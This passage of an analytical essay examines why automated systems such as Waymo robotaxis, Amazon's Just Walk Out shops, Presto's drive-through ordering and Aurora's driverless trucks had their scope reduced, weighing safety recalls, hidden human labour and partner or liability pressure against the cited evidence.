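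Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in the affected area. After more than 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so the figure overstates the effect of the backlog.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a Waymo in the way of firefighters at the substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 PM, well before the surge in requests. Another Waymo stopped an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 PM and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency cautions that its records are not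 designed to measure the effects of autonomous vehicles, and that those effects are hard to separate from the power cut's.

Reports of obstructions peaked between 6 PM and 8 PM, after the suspension, which stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already on the street. The same power cut had overloaded the remote desk and the hotline, both meant to help when something went wrong. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Answering one car's request may not get it moving if the car in front is still waiting.

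Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the rule that made cars wait at junctions was part of the software's design. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how operators use remote assistance.

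Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out, so the suspension was not a lasting scope reduction. To fix the problem, Waymo added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should make a repeat less likely, but it works by taking people out of some decisions. The claim that Waymo's cars cross dark junctions safely now depends more on the software and less on somebody confirming its judgment.

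At a hearing on January 9, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily released the number of stops, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At another hearing in March, it would not give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say how long cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo had already published its worldwide headcount, but that doesn't show how many people were answering requests on the evening of the power cut.

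### Amazon's cashierless shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take from the shelves, then charges them after they leave. If a person has to check the video, the receipt may arrive later. Shoppers can therefore miss a backlog of these checks, whereas a backlog of robotaxis waiting for human help becomes visible when the cars stop in the road.

In mid-2022 a team of over 1,000 workers in India labelled images to train Amazon's system and checked some purchases, according to The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), which revisits the outlet's 2023 story. The number of sales they checked is disputed. Blue Book Services' *Amazon walks away from Just Walk Out technology* repeats The Information's figure of about 700 in every 1,000, compared with an internal target of 50. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free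 Stores* gives the target as 20 to 50.

Amazon told Business Insider that its staff validated only "a small minority of shopping visits". In a later post, Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on people "watching from afar" and said that staff did not watch live video to generate receipts. That doesn't rule out checking recorded video afterwards. The two sides may also have been counting different things, since reviewing a sale can mean labeling a clip to train the software or correcting a bill, and only correcting a bill does the system's job for it. An outsider would need to know how many receipts a person approved or changed before Amazon charged the customer.

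In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the US (Del Rey, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, 2024). It kept the system in its small Go shops, in some smaller Fresh shops in Britain and at other retailers (NPR, *Amazon says it is removing Just Walk Out technology*, 2024). Amazon said that people doing a large weekly shop want to see a running total, which its Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen, provides.

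Many headlines instead connected the removal to the reviewers in India. Both explanations fit Amazon's decision to remove the system from large shops first, because a full trolley makes people care more about the total and also gives the cameras more chances to make a mistake that somebody has to correct.

The system's later growth is some evidence against the idea that human review had made it unworkable. Other retailers used it at more than 140 locations in April 2024 and at over 360 by January 2026, when Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops. That growth would be surprising if people still had to check seven in ten sales, unless the checks were very cheap.

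### Presto's drive-through orders

The evidence about Presto is harder to dispute because a regulator obtained its internal messages. Presto sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the system worked. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto first deployed its own speech-recognition software in September 2022. The software turned the customer's words into text, and a remote worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. Workers entered every order. With a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, they still had to enter about 70 percent of orders.

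Meanwhile, Presto was telling investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent, but counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If the overseas workers entered all of 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on four, Presto's method would give a non-intervention rate of 96 percent, even though the software had completed no orders by itself.

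Some executives were uneasy about this, and one warned in January 2023 that investors didn't know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto published the details between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. Even by Presto's narrow definition, the non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent across the restaurants using the company's own software.

Amazon and its critics disagree about how often people stepped in, but Presto left most of the people out of the count. Robotaxi figures can have a similar problem. Markey's letter mentions an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey couldn't explain the gap. The two numbers may count different events, but without definitions nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

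Presto's first version also depended on people far more than a robotaxi does, because it couldn't take an order without its overseas workers. If Waymo's cars lose contact with remote staff, they should be able to find a place to pull over. Two systems could therefore receive the same number of human answers per hour but behave very differently when those answers stop.

### The minimum figures to request

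An outsider doesn't need a company's manuals or source code to judge how much work people still do. These figures would cover most of it:

1. Requests per 1,000 miles, or per 100 orders or sales, along with the share that a person answered and the share in which the answer changed what the system did.
2. The time each answer took, and how long requests waited for one. The average wait isn't enough, because it can look excellent in a month that includes one disastrous evening. The company should also give the wait that 99 percent of requests stayed under, and the average for the worst hour.
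3. The number of people on duty and the number of systems running at the same moment, both on average and at the busiest hour. The count of people should include contractors, overseas staff and anyone in a following car.
4. What the system does if nobody answers, and how often it has done so. For vehicles, this should include the number, length and location of stops over two minutes, which San Francisco wants companies to disclose.
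5. How many human answers were wrong, and how many of those the system followed.
6. How often a person took direct control, and at what speed.

Each figure needs a definition of what counts as an intervention and whose interventions count. The figure should also cover the same roads, shops or tasks before and after any change in staffing. If a company takes the monitor out of the vehicle and total human attention stays near 60 minutes per vehicle-hour, the monitor's work has only moved outside the vehicle. If total attention falls to two minutes and stops and wrong answers don't increase, the software has probably taken over most of the job.

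## Testing for a safety cause: incidents, restrictions and fixes

Of the possible reasons for a retreat, a safety problem is the easiest to test from outside, because it should leave a dated series of incidents, restrictions and repairs. Four questions test for one:

1. Did incidents come first? The gap between incident and cut should be days or weeks. A near miss from the previous year explains very little.
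2. Does the restriction match the hazard? An outsider can compare the two by road type, city, hour and weather. A cut that is too narrow leaves part of the danger in place. One that is far too wide may mean that the company hasn't located the fault, or that it had another motive.
3. Does the company lift the restriction when a fix arrives? If service returns without a fix, or stays away long after one, safety was probably not the whole reason.
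4. Does the problem return? A recurrence doesn't count against a safety motive, but it suggests that the company misjudged its fix.

Waymo's freeway service went through this sequence twice in 2026, and the company's recall reports supply most of the dates.

### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

According to Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on April 11, and the same thing happened five more times on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

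On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the adjacent lane and into active roadworks. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

The incidents came first, by one day in May. Waymo's chronology also has some outside support. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's May 19 post about a Waymo that "blasted through cones" and drove away from police. California's DMV has also referred to incidents on May 18.

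Accounts differ on who acted first. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that the pause began after regulators found that the software was not reliably recognising construction zones. Waymo's chronology mentions no regulator before the pause, and an agency would have had only one day to reach that finding. The company's version is more plausible.

### How well the restrictions matched the hazard

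In April, Waymo responded to a problem with planned closures by giving its cars better notice of them. That fit the hazard as the company then understood it, since it can look up planned closures and mark them on a map. But the May events happened because the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better notice of closed ramps would not have stopped a car from swerving between cones to avoid something else.

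The extent of the April restriction is unclear because Waymo's report doesn't name the freeways or give an end date. Bay Area cars were on freeways on May 18, and *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (Roy and Gomes, 2026) lists Phoenix among the cities that had freeway trips before the May pause. So the restriction had either ended by then or never covered every freeway.

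The May restriction was much broader. Waymo stopped freeway trips even in Los Angeles and Miami, where its report lists no events, but kept driving on city streets everywhere. This is almost exactly what one would expect from a fault in shared software, and a dispute with one partner or a few unprofitable routes would be unlikely to cause it.

The restriction was also broad because Waymo did not yet know why its cars were entering roadworks, so it could not safely set a narrower limit than avoiding freeways altogether. The restriction would last "until the root causes could be identified" and addressed.

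### The June fix and the return to freeways

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information and decided on a recall on June 8. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives June 12 as the date of Waymo's report, although the published version is dated June 17. The letter describes the remedy as still under development.

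Waymo told NHTSA in a July 2 update that it had begun installing new software on June 16, started to resume freeway operations on June 25 and updated every driverless car by June 29. The new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. These changes address both causes Waymo gave for the May events.

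Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. This was a sensible precaution, but it suggests Waymo did not expect the software to keep every car out. The restored service may therefore have depended more on people than it did before the pause.

Barmann reports that Waymo didn't announce the return of freeway rides for passengers until the end of July, starting in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. The "freeway operations" of June 25 therefore can't have been the ordinary public service. The five weeks in between look like a trial period, perhaps with employees or empty cars, but Waymo didn't say in its update who was on board. Someone relying only on the filing would date the end of the scope reduction more than a month too early.

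Still, the restriction stayed until there was new software, and service came back in stages, as one would expect if safety were the cause.

### Closed lanes again in October and November

Waymo's next recall report, 26E086, describes at least eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6 the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the date of those last entries.

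The regulator gives a slightly different date. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on November 5. If both dates are right, those three are among the eight earlier entries, and the DMV's public explanation left out the three on November 9. Alternatively, one of the dates may be wrong.

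On November 6 a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The June software had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway.

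On November 11, the California DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, MyNewsLA reports in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restrictions will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department gave no timetable.

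Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways but put employees back behind the wheel.

The order and the suspension came on the same day, so it is hard to know whether Waymo would have stopped without the order. In May it stopped within a day, without an order from any regulator. In the autumn Waymo kept its cars on freeways through eight entries over five weeks, then through a failed update. This suggests the order was the deciding factor in California. But Waymo also stopped in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the DMV has no authority, which is consistent with a software fault in its cars everywhere.

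On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Press reports differ on how many vehicles the recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Wilkins gives "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, the same number as in the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a person. Somebody probably copied the old figure, and 4,488 is almost certainly right.

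As of November 30, Waymo had no final fix for the closed-lane problem. Its interim remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways.

### Why the problem may have returned

The accounts of the recall report list no entries into closed lanes between the end of July, when freeway rides were back, and October 1. Entries had happened on three separate days in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. At that rate, the nine weeks after the relaunch should have included about five such days. If such days occur independently, the chance of none is *e*^−5, or less than 1 percent, so luck does not easily explain the gap.

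One possible reason is that Waymo's cars drove far fewer freeway miles in August and September, while service was returning. Or the June software may have worked until a later release weakened it, as has happened before with Waymo's software near school buses. There may also have been earlier entries that Waymo left out of its chronology. Monthly freeway mileage and a list of software releases would help separate these explanations, but Waymo has published neither with its recalls.

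Whether a problem has recurred also depends on how it is defined. Driving past a ramp closure sign, swerving between cones and ignoring a traffic break could be three faults with three fixes, and an engineer might say that none of them had recurred. For a road worker behind the cones they are the same hazard, and the DMV took much the same view when it described "recurring incursions". The broader definition is the right one for judging a safety claim, because the public heard that the cars could handle freeway construction zones, not that engineers had removed one reason for entering them.

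### How long the public waited

| Restriction | Began | Became public | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways, after the Phoenix events | April 20 or soon after | June 17 | Up to 58 days | NHTSA |
| Roads prone to flooding | April 20 | By about May 11 | Up to three weeks | NHTSA |
| All freeways | May 19 | May 21 | 2 days | Roy and Gomes |
| California order and Waymo's nationwide suspension | November 11 | November 17 | 6 days | ABC News; Potter |

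The June recall report appears to be the first public record of the April freeway restriction. A day later, Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentioned that Waymo had restricted freeway driving before the May events. By then the restriction was about eight weeks old and a second, wider one had replaced it. A passenger who took a Bay Area freeway trip in early May could not have known that Waymos had entered closed construction zones six times in April.

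A two-day delay is hard to criticise, since a company needs time to work out what happened. The six days in November are harder to excuse, because the DMV had already decided that there was an "imminent hazard" and Waymo had already stopped the rides. The wait kept the reason from passengers and from regulators in other states who might have wanted it, though it exposed nobody to further danger from driverless freeway trips, which had ended.

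### Stated reasons and filed reasons

Waymo's public statements were mostly true but much less informative than its filings. In May, it cited "technical learnings" about construction zones. Waymo explained only in its June filing that these concerned cars driving through the zones at speed. The company had also expected to resume the routes "soon", but passengers waited about ten weeks.

The November statements are more misleading. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". Isolated incidents should have little to do with one another, but Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 entries, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, and these kept happening on the same type of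 road, in the same kind of lane and after Waymo had announced a fix. The company may have meant that 24 is a tiny number compared with all of its trips.

The filings did not directly contradict the stated reason in any of these cases. Waymo said the May pause was about construction zones, which was true. The filings and the stated reasons differed in the details an outsider would need to judge the danger: how many cars were involved, how fast they were going, and whether anyone was working there.

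### Floods and a remedy made of restrictions

Waymo's flood recall is unusual because its first remedy was a scope reduction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) begins with an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The defect was that on faster roads a car might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

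The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to restrict them at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It described the result as a narrower "approved scope of operation". On April 24, its Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, acknowledges the report. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

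Such a restriction does not make a driving system better at recognising deep water. The system's safety depends on someone using forecasts and maps to predict where the water will be, and keeping the cars away. If the prediction misses a flooded street, a car that drives there can still fail to recognise the danger.

An early test of this approach came on May 20, exactly a month after the restriction began, when an empty Waymo stopped in flood water in Atlanta. The recall concerned faster roads, and Reuters did not report the speed limit on that street. The restriction may have failed to keep the car off a road it covered, or, if the street was a slow one, it may have worked as designed but been too narrow. In either case the hazard extended beyond the area Waymo had closed off, and Waymo responded by closing the whole city to its cars.

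### School buses and the restriction Waymo refused

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how Waymo's cars came to break such rules. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before a software release dated August 20, 2025. That release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the system could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive it past the extended stop arm.

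The first known case was on September 22, and Waymo's own monitoring found it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia and judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. On October 30 Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and by November 17 every affected car had it. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on November 14. Its chronology lists no restriction on where or when the cars drove in the meantime.

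Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving around the times when children were arriving at and leaving school, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a repost of a news story, and NHTSA asked the company on November 24 whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. When it announced its recall, it said it believed its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

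By then the district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a Waymo drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

In the flood recall, Waymo introduced new restrictions within hours of a single empty car ending up in deep water, but it introduced none after a dozen citations near schoolchildren. Waymo did have reasons for not restricting service. It had a fix ready fairly quickly, it knew of no collisions, and its cars' sensors for avoiding people still worked. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. But the district was asking for a pause of perhaps a few hours on school days in one city, far less than Waymo gave up when it left every freeway. So although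 a restriction can show that a company saw a hazard, the lack of one doesn't show that there was no hazard, or even that the company had missed it.

The fix didn't end the incidents. The remote employee's mistake that led a Waymo to pass a school bus as children boarded happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, about eight weeks after the fix. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's software had stopped correctly this time, so the fix may have corrected the original fault while the employee introduced another.

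On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of the remedy, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the fix. Whether this shows that the fix failed depends on how long the two periods were. The fault was on the road for about eight weeks before the fix, and roughly 35 school weeks followed if NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query. At an unchanged weekly rate, about four in five incidents would fall in the later period, and more if the number of cars grew. A bare majority would therefore mean that incidents had become less frequent, while 80 percent or more could mean no improvement.

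NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. The count does establish that the remedy failed to bring illegal passes close to zero, the result Waymo's confidence in December had suggested.

### A working safety process or a premature launch

Waymo describes its November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and there is a reasonable case for that view. Its monitoring found the first school-bus incident before anyone issued a citation for it. Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the May freeway events and on the same day as the April flood. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries, and it cites crash rates well below those of human drivers. Testing can't reproduce every work zone in America, so a company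 that expands slowly, monitors its cars closely and restricts them when something goes wrong is arguably doing what a careful company should.

The other view is that Waymo put its cars on freeways before showing that they could cope, or that its way of checking a fix is inadequate. Construction zones are routine on American freeways, so a safety case for freeways would have to cover them from the start. Waymo announced the June software as the remedy and restored service, but the same kind of entry happened again within about two months. Its November 6 update lasted three days. According to Potter, the DMV concluded that earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem.

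A company can be good at noticing failures and still be poor at predicting whether a fix will hold, because these are separate skills. The evidence that Waymo notices failures is strong, at least for the spring, although its slowness to stop in October weakens it. Its record of predicting whether fixes will hold is poor for all three hazards. Cars entered closed lanes after the freeway fix, one reached flood water despite the flood restriction, and others passed school buses after the school-bus fix. The flood case is the most doubtful, because nobody has published enough about the street in Atlanta. Even without it, the recurrences are better evidence of weak validation than the pauses are of good validation, because a pause happens only after the checks before launch have missed something.

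It is hard to say whether Waymo launched too early when it opened freeways to the public in November 2025. The first freeway events Waymo lists came five months later, and a company can't be expected to foresee everything. The relaunch at the end of July is easier to judge, because by then Waymo knew exactly which situation it had to test.

Waymo could have tested that situation on a closed track or in simulation, and probably did. Checking a fix by driving on real freeways and watching for incidents is much slower. The spring record has entries on three of 38 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed 38 days without an entry, at the same mileage, to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. The trial period before passengers returned was about 35 days, just short of that, and it was even weaker evidence if the cars drove fewer miles than in the spring. To show in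 the same way that a future fix had cut the rate to a tenth, Waymo would need 380 days without an entry.

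## Testing for liability and partner pressure

Waymo's May and November freeway pauses applied in every city where it offered freeway trips. Scope reductions caused by legal exposure should instead vary with contracts, insurance and state law, and a company may make them even while believing that its system is safe.

### Why a company might restrict a system it trusts

Removing the driver from a truck could make crashes rarer but each crash more expensive for its manufacturer. After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually sues the driver and the haulage company. If nobody was driving, the companies that made the truck and its software are the obvious defendants.

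Suppose a manufacturer supplies ten trucks for a driverless service and makes $20,000 on each, or $200,000 in all. If it estimates a 1 in 500 chance of a crash that costs it $150 million in damages, its expected loss is $300,000. It would be better off keeping a person in the cab, even if the driverless trucks crashed half as often as ordinary ones.

Lawsuits over past crashes can add to the pressure. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. About $200 million of that was punitive damages, which punish a company's conduct rather than compensate victims. A company facing such a case has a reason to add a monitor, because after a second similar crash a jury could find that it had known of the danger and continued anyway.

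Insurers can make a monitor a condition of cover, or raise premiums until an unmonitored service is unprofitable. Suppliers can withhold parts, technical support or consent. Regulators can attach conditions to a permit, and a company may give up night driving to protect the rest of its service. But permit conditions are hard to classify, since regulators usually impose them for safety reasons. Advertising law mainly affects what a company says, so a company may respond by renaming a product without changing how it works.

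### What legal or partner pressure looks like

A partner's request is the most direct sign of partner pressure, but a company could blame a partner to avoid admitting its own fault. The claim is more credible if the partner confirms the request, especially if the partner gains nothing by it.

The boundaries of the restriction are usually better evidence. If one manufacturer's trucks carry a monitor and another's don't on the same road, that suggests a contract is the reason, although a difference between the trucks could also explain it.

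The third sign is new wording with unchanged behaviour. An outsider can compare the owner's manual and software release notes from before and after the change. If the system still works on the same roads and requires as much of the driver as before, the company has changed its claim but not the system's scope.

### Aurora's observer and PACCAR's request

Aurora began its driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston on May 1, 2025, with two trucks from PACCAR, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth. Under a 2021 agreement, PACCAR supplies trucks prepared for autonomy and Aurora supplies the self-driving technology.

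Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that on May 14 the short seller Bleecker Street Research published a report claiming that Aurora did not have PACCAR's permission for a commercial driverless service. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the firm had a financial motive to criticize Aurora. But two days later Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that PACCAR had asked for a person in the driver's seat.

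Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, attributed the request to prototype parts in PACCAR's base vehicle, the truck before Aurora adds its own equipment. Aurora agreed to move the observer, who had ridden in the back on some trips. Urmson was confident that the move was "not required to operate the truck safely", and cited a safety case with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, as well as more than 6,000 driverless miles.

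An outsider can't learn much from the number of tests without knowing how many involved the prototype parts. The mileage is even less useful because, by the rule of three, 6,000 miles without a failure would be consistent with a part that fails every 2,000 miles on average.

The companies also describe the person in the front seat differently. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) reports an Aurora spokesperson as saying that observers never intervene while the truck is driving itself and could sit in any seat. Trucking Dive explains that their job is to help a truck get going again after it has pulled over, for example because of a burst tyre. Insurance Journal, however, wrote that the person could intervene if necessary.

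If Aurora is right, the observer is a poor safeguard against a faulty part, since someone who isn't allowed to touch the controls can't do much if the brakes fail. The request would then make more sense as legal or reputational protection. But PACCAR may expect the observer to grab the wheel in an emergency, whatever Aurora's policy.

PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, seemed to think of this person as a driver. "Having the driver in seems like the smartest idea," he told analysts in July 2025, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *PACCAR Q2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). He gave safety as the reason, but almost any manufacturer would say that, whatever its motive. His answer when asked what Aurora would need to achieve is more informative. He said things should be "fully production" and validated first, which agrees with Urmson's account of prototype parts and sets a standard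 that Aurora's software could not meet through good driving alone.

The two companies had different interests. PACCAR delivered 39,300 trucks that quarter, so two driverless ones were worth almost nothing to it, while a fatal crash could have been very costly. Aurora's whole business depends on removing the driver. Aurora may well have been sincere in saying the observer was unnecessary, but it had a strong commercial incentive to reach that conclusion.

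### The same service on another manufacturer's trucks

Aurora widened almost every other part of its operating domain while the observer was in the front seat. It added night driving in July 2025 and a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October, for which it had to validate how the trucks respond to dust storms, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Aurora Innovation Inc Earnings Call* (2025). If PACCAR or Aurora had lost confidence in the driving software, they would probably have restricted the routes, hours or weather as well.

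On the same October call, Aurora said it was buying ordinary trucks from a third manufacturer, International, and would convert them itself. Urmson called this a way to "take timing into our own hands". The trucks would run without a "partner-requested observer", and Aurora had no co-development partnership with International. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) confirms that PACCAR's condition applied when Aurora used PACCAR's trucks. So Aurora was openly choosing a manufacturer that had not asked for an observer.

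Aurora launched the International trucks on July 22, 2026, three weeks after the end of its target quarter. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that they started between Dallas and Houston, the route of the 2025 launch. *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that on longer routes a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back but has no part in the driving. Aurora had much the same arrangement before PACCAR's request.

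PACCAR had not changed its position. On July 28, Feight said the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Volvo, Aurora's other manufacturing partner, plans to begin driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027.

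| Truck | Manufacturer's role | Aurora hardware | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterbilt (PACCAR) | Development partner | First generation | PACCAR still wants a person at the wheel |
| International LT | Sells trucks to Aurora, with no development partnership | Second generation | Nobody required in the cab |
| Volvo VNL Autonomous | Development partner | Second generation | Driverless operation planned for early 2027 |

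The comparison fits the partner-pressure explanation well. Both manufacturers with a development partnership still had people in their trucks, and the one without a partnership did not. Volvo's trucks have the same generation of Aurora hardware as the International trucks, so the new hardware was not enough by itself to get the person out of the cab.

But both the trucks and the contracts differ. A driverless truck needs backup systems because nobody is there to take over if the main ones fail. Roush, an engineering company, installs the backup systems on the International trucks. In October 2025 Volvo was still validating the firmware, the low-level software that its trucks need for driverless operation. If PACCAR's prototype parts were unreliable, the result would be the same, with observers on the Peterbilts and none on the Internationals.

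Aurora's system had also changed since May 2025. The new long-range sensor detects objects 1,000 metres away, twice as far as the old one, and Aurora had spent more than a year improving its software. Aurora completed its safety case process for the new truck and hardware before the launch, according to Truck News' *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks, targets production scale-up* (2026). Because of these changes, even a convincing safety case for the International truck in 2026 wouldn't show that the Peterbilt was ready in 2025.

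Aurora's mileage can't settle the question either. The company had counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, before it launched the International trucks. Only about 6,000 of those miles came before the observer moved to the driver's seat, so someone was at the wheel for almost all of them. The miles are still good evidence about Aurora's software if the observers never touched the controls, but an outsider would need the intervention logs to check that.

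Even 440,000 miles is a short test of PACCAR's parts. By the rule of three, driving that far without a part failing would exclude only failure rates above about one per 147,000 miles. A truck driven as much as Aurora's busiest, which covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, could still have a failure about every eight months. PACCAR's caution is therefore easy to defend on safety grounds, although PACCAR may have had other reasons.

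Atlas Energy Solutions already runs some Peterbilts with nobody aboard on private roads in Texas and New Mexico, using technology from Kodiak AI, another self-driving developer. This suggests that PACCAR objects most strongly where its trucks could hit members of the public. PACCAR also has the most to fear from a lawsuit there, so the exception is consistent with concern about either safety or liability.

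Aurora almost certainly moved the observer because PACCAR asked it to. Aurora gave that reason at the time, Feight defended having a driver when asked about it, and Aurora then found trucks that came without the condition. It is much less clear whether PACCAR worried more about a part failing or about being sued if one did. Its test results for the prototype parts and its contract with Aurora would help answer that, but both are private.

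The way PACCAR eventually drops the condition may show why it wanted it. The two companies are planning a larger launch with Aurora's third-generation hardware, which should go into production in the second half of 2027. If PACCAR waits for production parts, that would fit a concern about the truck. If it first lets the existing Peterbilts run with no one aboard, under a new contract in which Aurora agrees to cover PACCAR's legal costs, liability would look like the main reason.

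### Two rules with opposite effects

Two US rules affect how quickly a company reduces a system's scope and how openly it explains why. The recall rules require a company to report a defect soon after deciding that it has one, which gives it a reason to delay that decision. Companies have less reason to delay safety measures, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how an injured person can use measures taken after the injury as evidence in court.

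Federal regulation 49 CFR 573.6 sets the five-working-day deadline. A manufacturer can't avoid the duty to report by never reaching a conclusion, because a federal court held in a 1983 case against General Motors that the duty also applies when a manufacturer should have determined that a defect was safety-related. In 2014, General Motors paid a $35 million penalty, then the maximum, for reporting faulty ignition switches too late.

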